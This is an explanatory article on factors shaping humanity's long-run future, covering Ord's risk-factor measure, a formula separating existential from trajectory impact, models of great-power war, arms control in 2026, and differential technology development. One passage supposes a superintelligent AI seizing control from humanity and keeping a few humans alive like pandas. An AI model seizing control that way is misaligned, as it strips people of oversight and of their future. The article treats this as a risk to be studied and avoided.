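# Factors that decide whether humanity's long-run future goes well or badly

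## What a mediating factor is and how its effect is calculated

Humanity's long-run trajectory is how well or badly civilisation goes over centuries and beyond. It became its own research subject after 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk, and reached a wider public in 2020 with the book *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Many who write about it are longtermists. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions.

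These writers disagree about whether that future is likely to go well. Some of the disagreement concerns particular dangers, such as engineered pandemics, but much of it concerns background conditions: whether the great powers (states with global interests and the military strength to defend them against rivals) stay at peace, which technologies arrive first, who holds power, and what they value. A mediating factor is a condition like these, which can change the chance of a catastrophe, or how good the future is if none occurs, without being a catastrophe itself.

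### Catastrophe, security and hope

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys or drastically curtails humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. Extinction is the clearest case, and Ord described two others in an interview with Andy Fitch for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. One is unrecoverable collapse, in which a disaster damages civilisation and the environment so badly that people live as foragers from then on. The other is permanent dystopia, which Ord calls "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime takes global power and nobody can ever escape its rule.

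Existential catastrophes differ from ordinary disasters because they are permanent. A war that killed half of all people would be the worst event in history, but if the survivors rebuilt, it would not be an existential catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what might end the species, makes a similar distinction between global catastrophes that would lead to extinction and those that would not.

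Human survival doesn't determine whether the long-run future goes well either. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a case in which a superintelligent AI system takes control from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, much as people keep giant pandas. This is an existential catastrophe even though our species survives. Conversely, our species might die out but leave behind a flourishing civilisation of successors.

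Ord's name for safety from all this is existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. "Stays low" is more demanding than it sounds. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, about a twentieth of the time it has already survived. Ord compares this with a risk that starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century. The chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is then

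$$(1-0.01)(1-0.009)(1-0.0081)\cdots \approx 0.905,$$

however many centuries go by. The product stays high because the risks form a geometric series, and the whole infinite series adds up to only 10%. So existential security is compatible with some risk in every century, provided that the risk keeps shrinking fast enough (or is tiny to begin with). In Ord's strategy for humanity, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out in its review of *The Precipice*, this comes first, and only afterwards does humanity take its time to work out what the best kind of future would be.

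In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord coined the term existential hope for the positive counterpart of existential risk, the chance of something extremely good happening. They called such an event a eucatastrophe, meaning one that greatly raises the expected value of the long-run future. Reaching existential security would be an obvious candidate. Another would be a lasting moral or political improvement that made survival much more valuable without changing its odds.

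It follows that "optimism" about the long-run future can mean confidence that humanity will avoid existential catastrophe, or it can mean the belief that the future will be very good if humanity does. People combine these in every way. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, which few would call cheerful, yet he told Fitch that his work gives him "a profound sense of optimism", because he sees almost no known limit to how good the future could be. (How good it *could* be is a claim about potential. How good it is *likely* to be, given survival, is a further question, and an optimist about the first may be a pessimist about the second.)

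Someone can be more confident than another person that humanity will survive, yet expect a worse future overall. In a made-up example, the best feasible future has a value of 1 and an existential catastrophe has a value of 0. One person gives humanity a five-in-six chance of avoiding catastrophe and expects a surviving civilisation to reach 0.9, so they assign the future an expected value of 0.75. Another is 99% sure that humanity will avoid catastrophe but expects a surviving civilisation to reach only 0.5, so they assign the future an expected value of about 0.5.

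### Risk factors and security factors

Ord worked on global health before he wrote about existential risk, and he borrowed a method from that field. Researchers who measure the global burden of disease divide ill health by its causes, such as cancer or heart attacks. They also estimate how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking isn't a disease, but they can measure its effect in the same units. Ord similarly asks how much existential risk would disappear if a given factor were removed.

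EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, an encyclopedia entry that cites Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, defines a risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that decreases it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) paraphrases Ord a little more widely, and also counts as a risk factor anything that reduces humanity's ability to respond to a catastrophe. The first definition already covers this, because if people respond worse, more disasters become permanent and the probability of an existential catastrophe goes up. But the wider definition identifies a separate causal route, and statisticians have terms for such routes.

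In statistics, a mediator lies on the causal path between a cause and its effect. Suppose that one more unit of a cause $A$ raises $M$ by $\alpha$ units, and one more unit of $M$ raises the outcome $Y$ by $\gamma$ units. In a simple linear model the effect of $A$ that runs through $M$ is then $\alpha\gamma$, and holding $M$ fixed makes that part of the effect vanish. A moderator $W$ changes the strength of a cause instead. The usual model is

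$$Y = \beta_1 A + \beta_2 W + \beta_3 AW,$$

in which one more unit of $A$ changes $Y$ by $\beta_1 + \beta_3 W$. The effect of $A$ depends on how much $W$ there is.

The literature on the long-run future deals with both mediators and moderators, and "mediating factor" covers both, a looser usage than in statistics. One condition can also have more than one role. Ord gave Fitch the example of mass unemployment, which could happen if machines come to do most human work. Desperate governments and opportunistic politicians might turn to new ideologies, as some did in the twentieth century, and one of those ideologies might lead to permanent dystopia. On that path, unemployment is the cause and the ideology is the mediator. But the same social strain could also leave countries less able to cope with an unrelated danger, such as an engineered pandemic, in which case unemployment is a moderator.

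The distinction matters for the size of the effect, because a moderator can only add much existential risk if the risks it acts on are already large. Climate change is an example. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord guesses that climate change has about a one in a thousand chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe over the century, and that it adds between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor. The mechanism he has in mind is mostly political, since nations that spend decades quarrelling over emissions have less attention and goodwill left for anything else.

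Ord suggested that even moderate warming might, through this stress, raise the biggest risks by about a tenth. His estimates for the two biggest are one in ten for AI and one in thirty for engineered pandemics, or roughly 13% together. If that 13% already includes the increase, the stress accounts for about 1.2 percentage points of it. The same proportional increase in the risk from natural pandemics, which he puts at one in 10,000, would account for about a thousandth of a percentage point. The 1.2-point result is slightly above the top of Ord's own range for climate change, and he said he was only sketching combinations of numbers, so the calculation illustrates how a moderator works but is poor evidence about the climate.

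### Ord's measure of a factor's contribution

Ord's question about any factor is how much existential risk would remain if the factor were gone. Let $X$ be the occurrence of an existential catastrophe within some period, such as the next hundred years, and let $f$ be the level of the factor. Write $f_{\text{now}}$ for its present level and $f_{\min}$ for the lowest level it could have. The factor's contribution to existential risk is

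$$\Pr(X \mid f = f_{\text{now}}) - \Pr(X \mid f = f_{\min}).$$

For great-power war, Ord guesses that this difference is about a tenth of the total risk, or one in sixty. For a security factor, the present level is compared with the highest level rather than the lowest.

The measure is useful because it puts factors and direct risks on one scale. Ord complained to Wiblin and colleagues that people who care about existential risk see someone who works on asteroids as an ally, but not someone who works on easing tension between China and America. Asteroids pose far less than one percentage point of risk, and tension between the two countries may well contribute more.

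The vertical bar in the formula must mean "if we brought it about", not its usual "given that we learn". If we learned that the next century would contain no great-power war, that would also be evidence that its leaders and institutions were good. Good leaders and institutions lower existential risk in other ways too, so the drop in our estimate would overstate the effect of peace itself. Ord avoids this by imagining a button that removes the factor from the world as it is.

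Contributions also overlap. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 10% and can happen only if two countries are hostile and their laboratories are careless. Removing either the hostility or the carelessness would remove the whole 10%, so each factor contributes 10 percentage points. These contributions should not be added together or read as shares of a whole, because each is calculated assuming the other factor stays the same.

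A factor that contributes a lot to the risk is not necessarily a good one to work on. The formula compares the present with the complete removal of a factor, while real projects shift a factor slightly. Their value depends on how steeply the risk changes around the present level and how far a given effort moves the factor. Ord called the whole idea "a dangerous observation" for a related reason. Nearly everything that people already think worthwhile, such as better education, might be a security factor of some size. He worried that people working on specific and neglected risks would drift into generic good causes, where thousands of others already work and one more person changes very little.

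*A critique of The Precipice* lists the treatment of risk and security factors among the parts of Ord's chapter that hold up well, but it is much more critical of the probabilities used as inputs. Ord's figures rest on his own judgement, general knowledge and consultation with experts, and there is no record of past existential catastrophes against which to check such judgements. The critique's four writers could not agree whether numbers of this kind are better than none. Their disagreement seems reasonable, because although the subtraction is exact, both probabilities are guesses, and one of them describes a world that nobody has seen.

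### Separating survival from the quality of the future

Ord's measure also leaves out factors that make the surviving future better or worse without changing the probability of catastrophe. When his interviewers suggested that severe warming might leave a population too small ever to settle space, he doubted it, but added that if humanity lost half its potential, that would be half as bad as an outright existential catastrophe. When losses can be partial, a probability alone can't describe a factor's effect.

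*Beyond Existential Risk* supplies a formula that keeps the two effects apart. It applies to actions, though one can treat "remove this factor" as an action. Let $C$ be the state of existential catastrophe and $V$ the value of the future. Let $b$ be a baseline action, which the paper describes as simply wasting the time or money under one's control, and let $x$ be the action in question. Then:

- $P_x$ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does $x$, and $P_b$ is the same probability under the baseline.
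- $K_x$ is the expected value of the future if one does $x$ *and* no existential catastrophe occurs, and $K_b$ is the same quantity under the baseline.

Measure value so that catastrophe counts as zero. The expected value of doing $x$ is then $P_xK_x$, and that of the baseline is $P_bK_b$. Take the difference, subtract $P_xK_b$ and add it back, and the result is

$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

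The term $(P_x - P_b)K_b$ is the action's existential impact, the part of its expected value that comes from changing the probability of existential catastrophe. The term $P_x(K_x - K_b)$ is its trajectory impact, the part that comes from changing how good the future is if no such catastrophe occurs. If $x$ is the removal of a risk factor, $P_x - P_b$ is the factor's contribution as Ord defines it. His measure therefore captures existential impact, up to the constant $K_b$, but not trajectory impact.

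The paper's test case is a strong world government. In its scenario, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth, and the risk that one of them does so this century is 1%. A world government would eliminate that risk. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at every future time.

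With $K_b = 1$, the other values are $P_b = 0.99$, $P_x = 1$ and $K_x = 0.95$. The existential impact is $(1 - 0.99) \times 1 = +0.01$ and the trajectory impact is $1 \times (0.95 - 1) = -0.05$, so forming the government is a net loss of 0.04. Bostrom once proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under Maxipok, the government should be formed, because only the existential impact of +0.01 counts.

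The verdict reverses if the baseline risk is high enough. A government that removes all of a risk $r$ but reduces the future's value by 5% breaks even at $r = 5\%$, and against a risk of one in six it produces a net gain of about 0.12. Unrelated dangers don't change the break-even point. If humanity has a five-in-six chance of surviving them, regardless of what it does about terrorism, the gain and the loss both shrink by a sixth and the sign of the net effect stays the same.

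The phrase "at every future time" matters much more, because it implies lock-in, meaning that some values, institutions or distribution of power become effectively permanent. Suppose instead that civilisation lasts a million years, each equally valuable, and that the authoritarian control ends after the first thousand. The loss is then 5% of a thousandth of the future's value, or 0.00005, and the government is clearly worth having. Anyone relying on the example therefore needs a reason to expect that political arrangements can last about as long as civilisation. They also need to assume that the value of surviving futures varies by degrees, which defenders of Maxipok dispute.

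The line between the two kinds of impact is less firm than the algebra suggests. If the government instead did no harm in most cases but brought a 5% chance of a permanent dystopia worth nothing, then $P_x$ would be 0.95 and $K_x$ would be 1. The existential impact would be $0.95 - 0.99 = -0.04$, the trajectory impact would be zero, and the total would be the same as before. Replacing a certain small loss with a small chance of total loss moves the whole loss from trajectory impact to existential impact, so someone following maxipok would now reject the government. The claim that a factor "matters for trajectory and not for existential risk" is therefore about how the possible losses are distributed as well as their average size.

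Setting every catastrophe at zero hides something too. A painless extinction and an eternity under a cruel regime are both existential catastrophes, and most people would not call them equally bad. Let $D_x$ and $D_b$ be the expected value of the future, given that a catastrophe does occur, under the action and under the baseline. The change in expected value becomes

$$(P_x - P_b)(K_b - D_b) + P_x(K_x - K_b) + (1 - P_x)(D_x - D_b).$$

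The last term matters most to people who worry about s-risks, which are risks of suffering far greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. A condition that made dystopias less cruel, without making them less likely, would score zero on Ord's measure and on both terms of the simpler formula.

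## The view that relations between great powers decide

Ord attributes a tenth of his one-in-six total risk to the threat of great-power war. That share, roughly 1.7 percentage points, is larger than the risk from many direct threats and about 17 times his figure for climate change as a direct cause of catastrophe. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he said that all natural risks together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, can't be much higher than one in 10,000 per century. On his numbers, the threat of war therefore adds more than 150 times as much risk as all natural dangers combined.

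Ord's two reasons were that, without that threat, countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Neither reason depends on actual fighting, and his examples of great-power war include the Cold War (as a "cold example") alongside the two world wars. The imaginary button in his measure therefore removes decades of hostility as well as the fighting, which makes the factor larger but harder to define.

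In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, Ord described how American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The Americans didn't know the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew thought the charges were real. The captain ordered the crew to fire the torpedo, and the political officer consented. Their agreement would have been enough on any other submarine in the group, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Kennedy had promised full-scale retaliation for any nuclear attack on American forces. Ord added that the captain might have backed down anyway, and that humanity would probably have survived a full-scale nuclear war. The story is good evidence that peace sometimes depended on luck, but weaker evidence that humanity nearly ended.

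Ord's other factors, such as climate change, mass unemployment and education, are less precise. He also thinks humanity is impatient and imprudent, like an adolescent who risks the rest of their life for the next eight hours. Eight hours is about as small a part of a human life as eight years, or a couple of election cycles, is of the million years a typical species survives. He thinks the remedy is partly for individuals to think better and partly institutions that stop countries from pursuing their own interests at everyone's expense. If one country holds off on a dangerous technology, another may develop it and produce a similar risk.

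Ord gives no estimates for education, patience or institutions. These factors also overlap heavily with great-power war, since countries that coordinate well are less likely to fight. His estimate of a tenth for war is a single overall guess, not broken down by the ways a war might lead to catastrophe.

### Five paths from rivalry to catastrophe

Stephen Clare gives such a breakdown in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), which he wrote under the name poppinfresh. Clare did most of the work at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. He spoke to about 20 experts but has no academic background in international relations. He counts the United States, China, India and Russia as great powers, which together account for about half of the world's military spending.

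His estimates for the period to 2100 are:

- about 35% for a serious, direct conflict between great powers
- about 10% for a war that kills more people than the Second World War
- 0.1% to 1% for a war on the scale of extinction
- 1% to 2% for an existential disaster due to great-power war.

International tension is the path closest to Ord's reasoning, but Clare left it out of his calculation because he was too unsure how large its effect is. Hostile countries find it harder to agree on treaties about pandemics or new weapons. They also spend more on risky military technology, because each fears the other will develop it first. The Cold War gives some support to both claims. According to *Great power conflict*, a profile Clare later wrote for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union also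 continued to develop biological weapons for decades after it signed the 1972 convention against them, and accidental releases killed dozens of people.

Nuclear war is a more familiar danger, but several uncertain things would have to happen for it to harm humanity's long-run future. The powers would have to use nuclear weapons, the fires would have to put enough smoke into the atmosphere to cause a severe nuclear winter, and the winter would have to do permanent damage to civilisation. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated that an exchange between the United States and Russia would have an 11% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter. Her estimate assumes that the basic research on nuclear winter is correct. That research is controversial, so Clare lowered the figure to about 5%.

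Clare worries much more about future weapons. The historian Ian Morris guesses that Western war-making capacity grew by a factor of 50 during the twentieth century, mostly because of new kinds of weapon. Nobody in the early 1930s could have described a hydrogen bomb, and Clare thinks forecasters today may be in the same position. He doesn't say which weapon would be the dangerous one, but the lists of candidates he cites include military AI, biotechnology and directed-energy weapons.

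The victor of a great war might also lock in its own values. The winners of the Second World War gave themselves permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and a future winner with much better surveillance might make its rule permanent. Clare assigns a 1% chance to a global totalitarian takeover after a war, and a 1% chance that such a takeover would be firm enough to count as an existential catastrophe, with no hope of different values anywhere in the world. Together, these make the chance of such a catastrophe one in 10,000 if the war happens. This result depends heavily on the second estimate, which anyone who thinks technology will make dictatorships much more durable would raise.

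The last path is a second disaster that strikes while civilisation is still weak. Clare again puts the chance at about one in 10,000, given a war. He relied on Rodriguez's work on whether a collapse would lead to extinction. A commenter, MichaelA, objected that her figures cover only fairly direct routes to extinction, and leave out a later catastrophe or a recovery that brings back industry but not decent politics. Clare replied that he had implicitly assumed the most dangerous period of history would pause while civilisation recovered, and agreed that this was "pretty questionable". Survivors might face engineered pathogens or powerful AI while their institutions were worse than before the war, so this path may well be more dangerous than he allowed.

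### Where the numbers come from

More than 99% of the risk in Clare's model comes from future weapons. He treats this risk as a chain of three steps, with separate probabilities for centuries with and without a great-power war. The values in this table are illustrative and fall within his ranges.

| Step | Clare's range, no war | Example, no war | Clare's range, war | Example, war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
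| New weapons arrive | over 50% | 0.6 | over 50% | 0.6 |
| They are deployed, if they arrive | 5% to 30% | 0.15 | 30% to 70% | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe follows, if they are deployed | 0.1% to 15% | 0.02 | 0.5% to 25% | 0.05 |
| All three | | 0.18% | | 1.5% |

With a 35% chance of war, the total risk is

$$0.35 \times 1.5\% + 0.65 \times 0.18\% \approx 0.64\%.$$

If war were impossible, the risk would still be 0.18%, because powerful new weapons could cause a catastrophe by accident. Removing war would therefore lower the risk by 0.46 percentage points, a little over a quarter of Ord's comparable figure of 1.7.

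If the chance of war is 35%, and each path has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in a war, the lock-in and second-disaster paths would together add only 0.007 percentage points of risk. The second-disaster path would have to be 15 times as likely as Clare thinks to matter even a tenth as much as future weapons do in a war.

These results are very sensitive to the inputs. If the chance of new weapons stays at 60% and the chance of war at 35%, setting every other input to the bottom of its range lowers the total to about 0.03%. Setting the other inputs to the top raises it to 5.4%, over 150 times as much. War's contribution varies from about 0.03 to 2.7 points. The most uncertain input is the chance of an existential catastrophe if someone deploys the weapons in a war, with the top of its range 50 times the bottom. It also has the least evidence behind it, because the weapons don't exist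 yet.

Clare points out that his 1% to 2% is close to Ord's estimate, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the two estimates count different risks and Clare already knew Ord's. Ord's reasons were cooperation and weapons-building, which belong mostly to the tension path, and Clare left that path out. Clare also describes the 1% to 2% both as the risk "due to Great Power war" and as the sum of all his paths, although the future-weapons path includes disasters in a century without war.

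The later profile for 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. It gives a wider range for the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century, between 0.05% and 2%. The top of that range is 40 times the bottom, which seems to reflect the current state of knowledge more accurately.

### Missing loops, missing actors and the benefits of rivalry

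Several of the academics Clare consulted disliked the model. They complained that it has no feedback loops. For example, new weapons can make countries more afraid of each other, and fear can make them build more weapons. In the worked example, new weapons have a 60% chance of arriving whether or not there is a war. But suppose that the end of great-power rivalry also ended some of the research, and cut this chance to 40%. The remaining risk would then be 0.12% instead of 0.18%. That is a small change, but a loop that also affected accidents and safety standards could have a much larger effect. (Any model that splits the future into separate paths has trouble with loops.)

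The model also leaves out everyone except the great powers. A rogue state might build weapons of mass destruction, and a regional quarrel might draw the great powers in, as in the Balkans in 1914. Clare left these actors out mainly for practical reasons, but also because he thinks most of the risk comes from direct dealings between great powers. Stefan Schubert was less sure, and argued in a comment on the post that if future weapons are devastating enough, a small country that has them could defeat one with a far larger economy. He suggested that the analysis should perhaps cover all actors with powerful weapons.

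Schubert's point is stronger for some weapons than for others. A weapon that needs a vast industrial programme will stay with large states for a while. Biotechnology spreads much faster, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he expects more of the risk from engineered pandemics this century to come from small groups who want to kill everyone than from states at war. Peace between America and China wouldn't change what such groups want, so it could help only indirectly, for instance by making it easier to agree on controls over dangerous materials.

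Clare also lists several ways in which tension might make the world safer, which is why he isn't sure whether its overall effect is good or bad.

Rival countries are more likely to adopt different policies, so they are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. On this argument, Covid-19 could have been worse if every country had copied a policy like America's. The argument is plausible when each country's mistakes mostly harm itself. It works badly for a weapon that can escape from one country and harm all the others, because more varied policies create more chances for one country to get it wrong.

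Tension also encourages defensive technology, which could protect people from accidents as well as attacks. These defences would make up for the extra weapons if they prevented enough accidents, but Clare has no estimate of how many they would prevent.

Finally, efforts to keep the peace can make a worse victor more likely if war breaks out anyway. Clare gives the example of the years before the Second World War. If the rise of fascism was inevitable, higher British and American military spending was probably good for the long run, even if it made the war more likely. Similarly, a country that cares about the long-term future might cut its forces to calm a rival and then lose to it. In Clare's model, the danger of a permanent victor is far smaller than the effect on future weapons. If the chance of lock-in after a war were 1% instead of 0.01%, however, it would be two-thirds as large as the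 entire 1.5% risk from future weapons in the worked example, and it would matter a great deal who wins.

Tension may still be bad on balance, but these arguments show that "reduce tension" is too crude a goal, because some ways of reducing it also weaken defences or leave a dangerous state stronger.

### Did war become less likely after 1945?

These estimates all depend on how likely a great-power war is, which scholars have debated for decades. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the years since 1945 the Long Peace, and the psychologist Steven Pinker popularised the idea (Tse, 2018, *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*). Pinker holds that the decline in violence is real. Those who agree with him about war usually point to nuclear deterrence, trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy.

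Democracies have almost never fought each other, but this can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war, because the Soviet Union was not a democracy. For the same reason, it provides little reassurance about China or Russia today. Nuclear deterrence better explains peace between great powers. It gives leaders a strong reason not to choose war, though it does less to prevent one that starts with a false alarm.

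In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) asked whether the peace is unusual. He used a record of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, in which a new war began every 1.91 years on average. He called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Five large wars began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years before that.

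To see how often luck alone would produce such a lull, Clauset simulated many histories, keeping the date of each war but drawing its size at random from the whole historical record. About 62% of these histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one. Such lulls are common because the sizes of wars follow a power law, a distribution in which most wars are small and a very few are enormous. Long quiet stretches are normal under a power law, and so is the sudden appearance of a war far larger than the rest. The violent period from 1914 to 1939, with ten large wars, isn't rare enough to stand out either, since about 11% of the simulations contained something like it.

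Clauset then estimated that the peace would have to last about another hundred years to be good evidence of a change. Even if no large war had begun anywhere after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

In an article from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also says that countries started fewer conflicts after the Cold War ended, but that he can otherwise find no downward trend in the incidence or deadliness of war over 200 years. The review *Forecasting* (2020) goes further, citing the statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb to claim that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

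Some of the disagreement with Pinker is about whether to divide war deaths by world population. Pinker's side often does, and population has grown so fast that almost any steady number of deaths then looks like a decline. Clauset objects that this treats each extra person anywhere as adding equally to violence everywhere, as though doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen worse. His objection is a good one if the question is what causes wars, but deaths per person is the right measure for someone who wants to know their own chance of dying in one.

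Clauset's test also has less statistical power than its headline result suggests. He says that his data include few large wars and that he can rule out only a dramatic change in the underlying process. The data, compiled by the Correlates of War project, are also patchy. Before 1920, the project counted a country as a state only if it had over 500,000 people and senior diplomats from Britain and France, so most of the early entries concern Europe and its neighbours, during a fairly calm period in European history.

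More importantly, the test covers all wars between states, while the existential worry is about a small subset of them, wars between great powers. 80,000 Hours gives a simpler calculation for that subset. Great powers have fought about two wars per century over the last 500 years, or roughly 2% per year. At that rate, the chance of 80 years without one is $0.98^{80}$, or about 20%. (Counting the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought until 1953, as a great-power war raises the figure to about 23%.) The 80 years without such a war are therefore weak evidence against a constant risk.

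Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the annual risk of a great-power war stayed at 2% after 1945 and that it fell to 0.4%. The chance of 80 years of peace would be 73% at the lower rate and 20% at the higher one. After seeing that peace, this person should be about 79% confident that the risk fell. They should still see about a 37% chance of a great-power war between now and 2100, because even a 0.4% annual risk adds up over 74 years, and they have a remaining 21% credence that the annual risk is still 2%.

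So the dispute matters more for the size of a war than for the chance of one, and Clare's 35% could be right even if Pinker is too. Clauset's constant process gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or around 35% by 2100. Clare gives only a 10% chance of a war deadlier than that, even though in 2022 he leaned towards the view that the risk hadn't changed. He seems to assume that great powers have become better at stopping wars before they reach that size, perhaps because of nuclear weapons, but the record of past wars can't confirm this.

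### Great-power relations in 2026

Long-run averages are also a poor guide to any particular decade, and relations have worsened in this one. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has killed or wounded an estimated one million people, according to 80,000 Hours, and Chinese and Indian soldiers fought deadly skirmishes on their border in 2020 and 2021. There are signs of the damage to cooperation that Ord and Clare describe. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States to protest American actions over Taiwan, and the Russian delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

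Nuclear arms control between the two biggest nuclear powers has largely lapsed. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It also let each side make up to 18 inspections a year, until the pandemic halted them in 2020 and the war in Ukraine hindered their return, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and half a year later the two governments were not discussing the subject.

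In late September the Kremlin said that arms control talks with the United States should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The two sides don't agree on who should take part. Trump wants China to join, but China replies that its arsenal is much smaller. Russia wants Britain and France included as well. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and will no longer publish its size, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*, which draws on the Russian broadcaster RT.

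Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won. A joint statement of this kind is welcome, but it does not limit warheads or provide for inspections.

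Talks on AI have made more progress. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". If Clare is right that nearly all of the danger comes from weapons that don't exist yet, talks about new technology could matter more for the long-run future than a successor to New START. But a channel for incidents doesn't restrict what either country builds, and their rivalry gives both a reason to build the technology first.

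## The view that the pace and order of technologies decide

If nearly all the danger from a great-power war comes from weapons that don't exist yet, as in Clare's model, then a lot depends on when those weapons arrive and what protection people have by then. Some writers therefore treat the timing of technology as the main factor. Bostrom cares most about the order in which technologies arrive. Economists who work on the subject have mostly studied pace, and disagree about whether faster progress makes humanity safer.

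### Why order matters even if everything arrives

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom mostly agrees with an objection people often raise to restricting a technology, that somebody will invent it sooner or later anyway. He thinks humanity will eventually gain every important capability that is possible, unless research more or less stops. But people can still change the order in which technologies arrive, and some technologies protect against others, so he recommends differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

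Suppose that a tool for designing viruses would create a 1% annual risk of existential catastrophe unless people also had a defence that could stop any new virus. If the tool arrives in 2040 and the defence in 2050, humanity faces ten years of this risk, or about 9.6% in total. If the two swap dates, the tool never creates this risk. Both technologies exist from 2050 in either case, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the order in which they arrive.

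As an example, Bostrom compares superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with advanced nanotechnology. A safe superintelligence could help humans control nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to help them control a superintelligence. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers, which is a reason to want superintelligence first, even though Bostrom considers it extremely dangerous. He also thinks a later superintelligence would probably be safer, because people would have had longer to prepare, so his argument about order doesn't settle how fast to develop AI.

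The idea is much older than its name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces something like it to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states, and they also developed defensive warfare and helped besieged cities, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the principle into advice for governments, companies and charitable funders. They recommend considering how technologies interact instead of judging each one separately. A safety technology makes a dangerous one less harmful, a defensive technology protects people from it, and a substitute does the same job with less risk. Their main precedent is the preferential support for low-emission energy, which they present as a model for risks beyond climate change.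 A funder could similarly fund vaccine research before funding work that makes viruses easier to engineer.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a more political version of this view called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. According to the news outlet Unchained, he first said that the "d" could stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. He complained that both AI enthusiasts and their opponents had too many plans that involved giving a few people extreme power and hoping they would use it wisely. Under d/acc, a defence has to work without giving a small group that kind of power, so protection against pandemics could include better air filters but not mass surveillance.

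His fullest recent statement, Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than speeding up defence. He would start with legal liability for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. So even a self-described accelerationist doesn't expect defence to win every race on its own. (Tobias Baumann, who writes about s-risks, has a different worry, that strong defences could also shield people who cause suffering.)

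### State risk and transition risk

Now keep the order fixed and change only the pace. Whether speed helps then depends on the kind of risk.

State risk accrues for as long as a dangerous state lasts. Two hostile countries with nuclear missiles on alert run some risk of an accident every year, so ending that situation in half the time would roughly halve the total risk. Transition risk arises once, from a change such as switching on a new kind of AI. Bostrom compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* explains that Bostrom called this "step risk" and that "transition risk" is Ord's term.

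Most real choices involve both kinds of risk. Suppose that a new technology would end all existential risk, but that adopting it today carries a one-off risk of 10%. Safety research halves this risk every ten years, but until the technology is adopted, the world faces an annual risk from its present state. The table shows the chance of surviving both risks.

| Delay before adoption | One-off risk | Survival if the state risk is 0.1% a year | Survival if the state risk is 1% a year |
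|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 years | 5% | 94.1% | 85.9% |
| 30 years | 1.25% | 95.8% | 73.0% |
| 50 years | 0.3% | 94.8% | 60.3% |

Another year of delay is worthwhile, roughly, if it lowers the transition risk by more than it adds in state risk. If the state risk is 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 28 years, but at 1% a year any delay makes things worse. If safety research made no progress, the transition risk would stay at 10% and waiting would be harmful in both cases.

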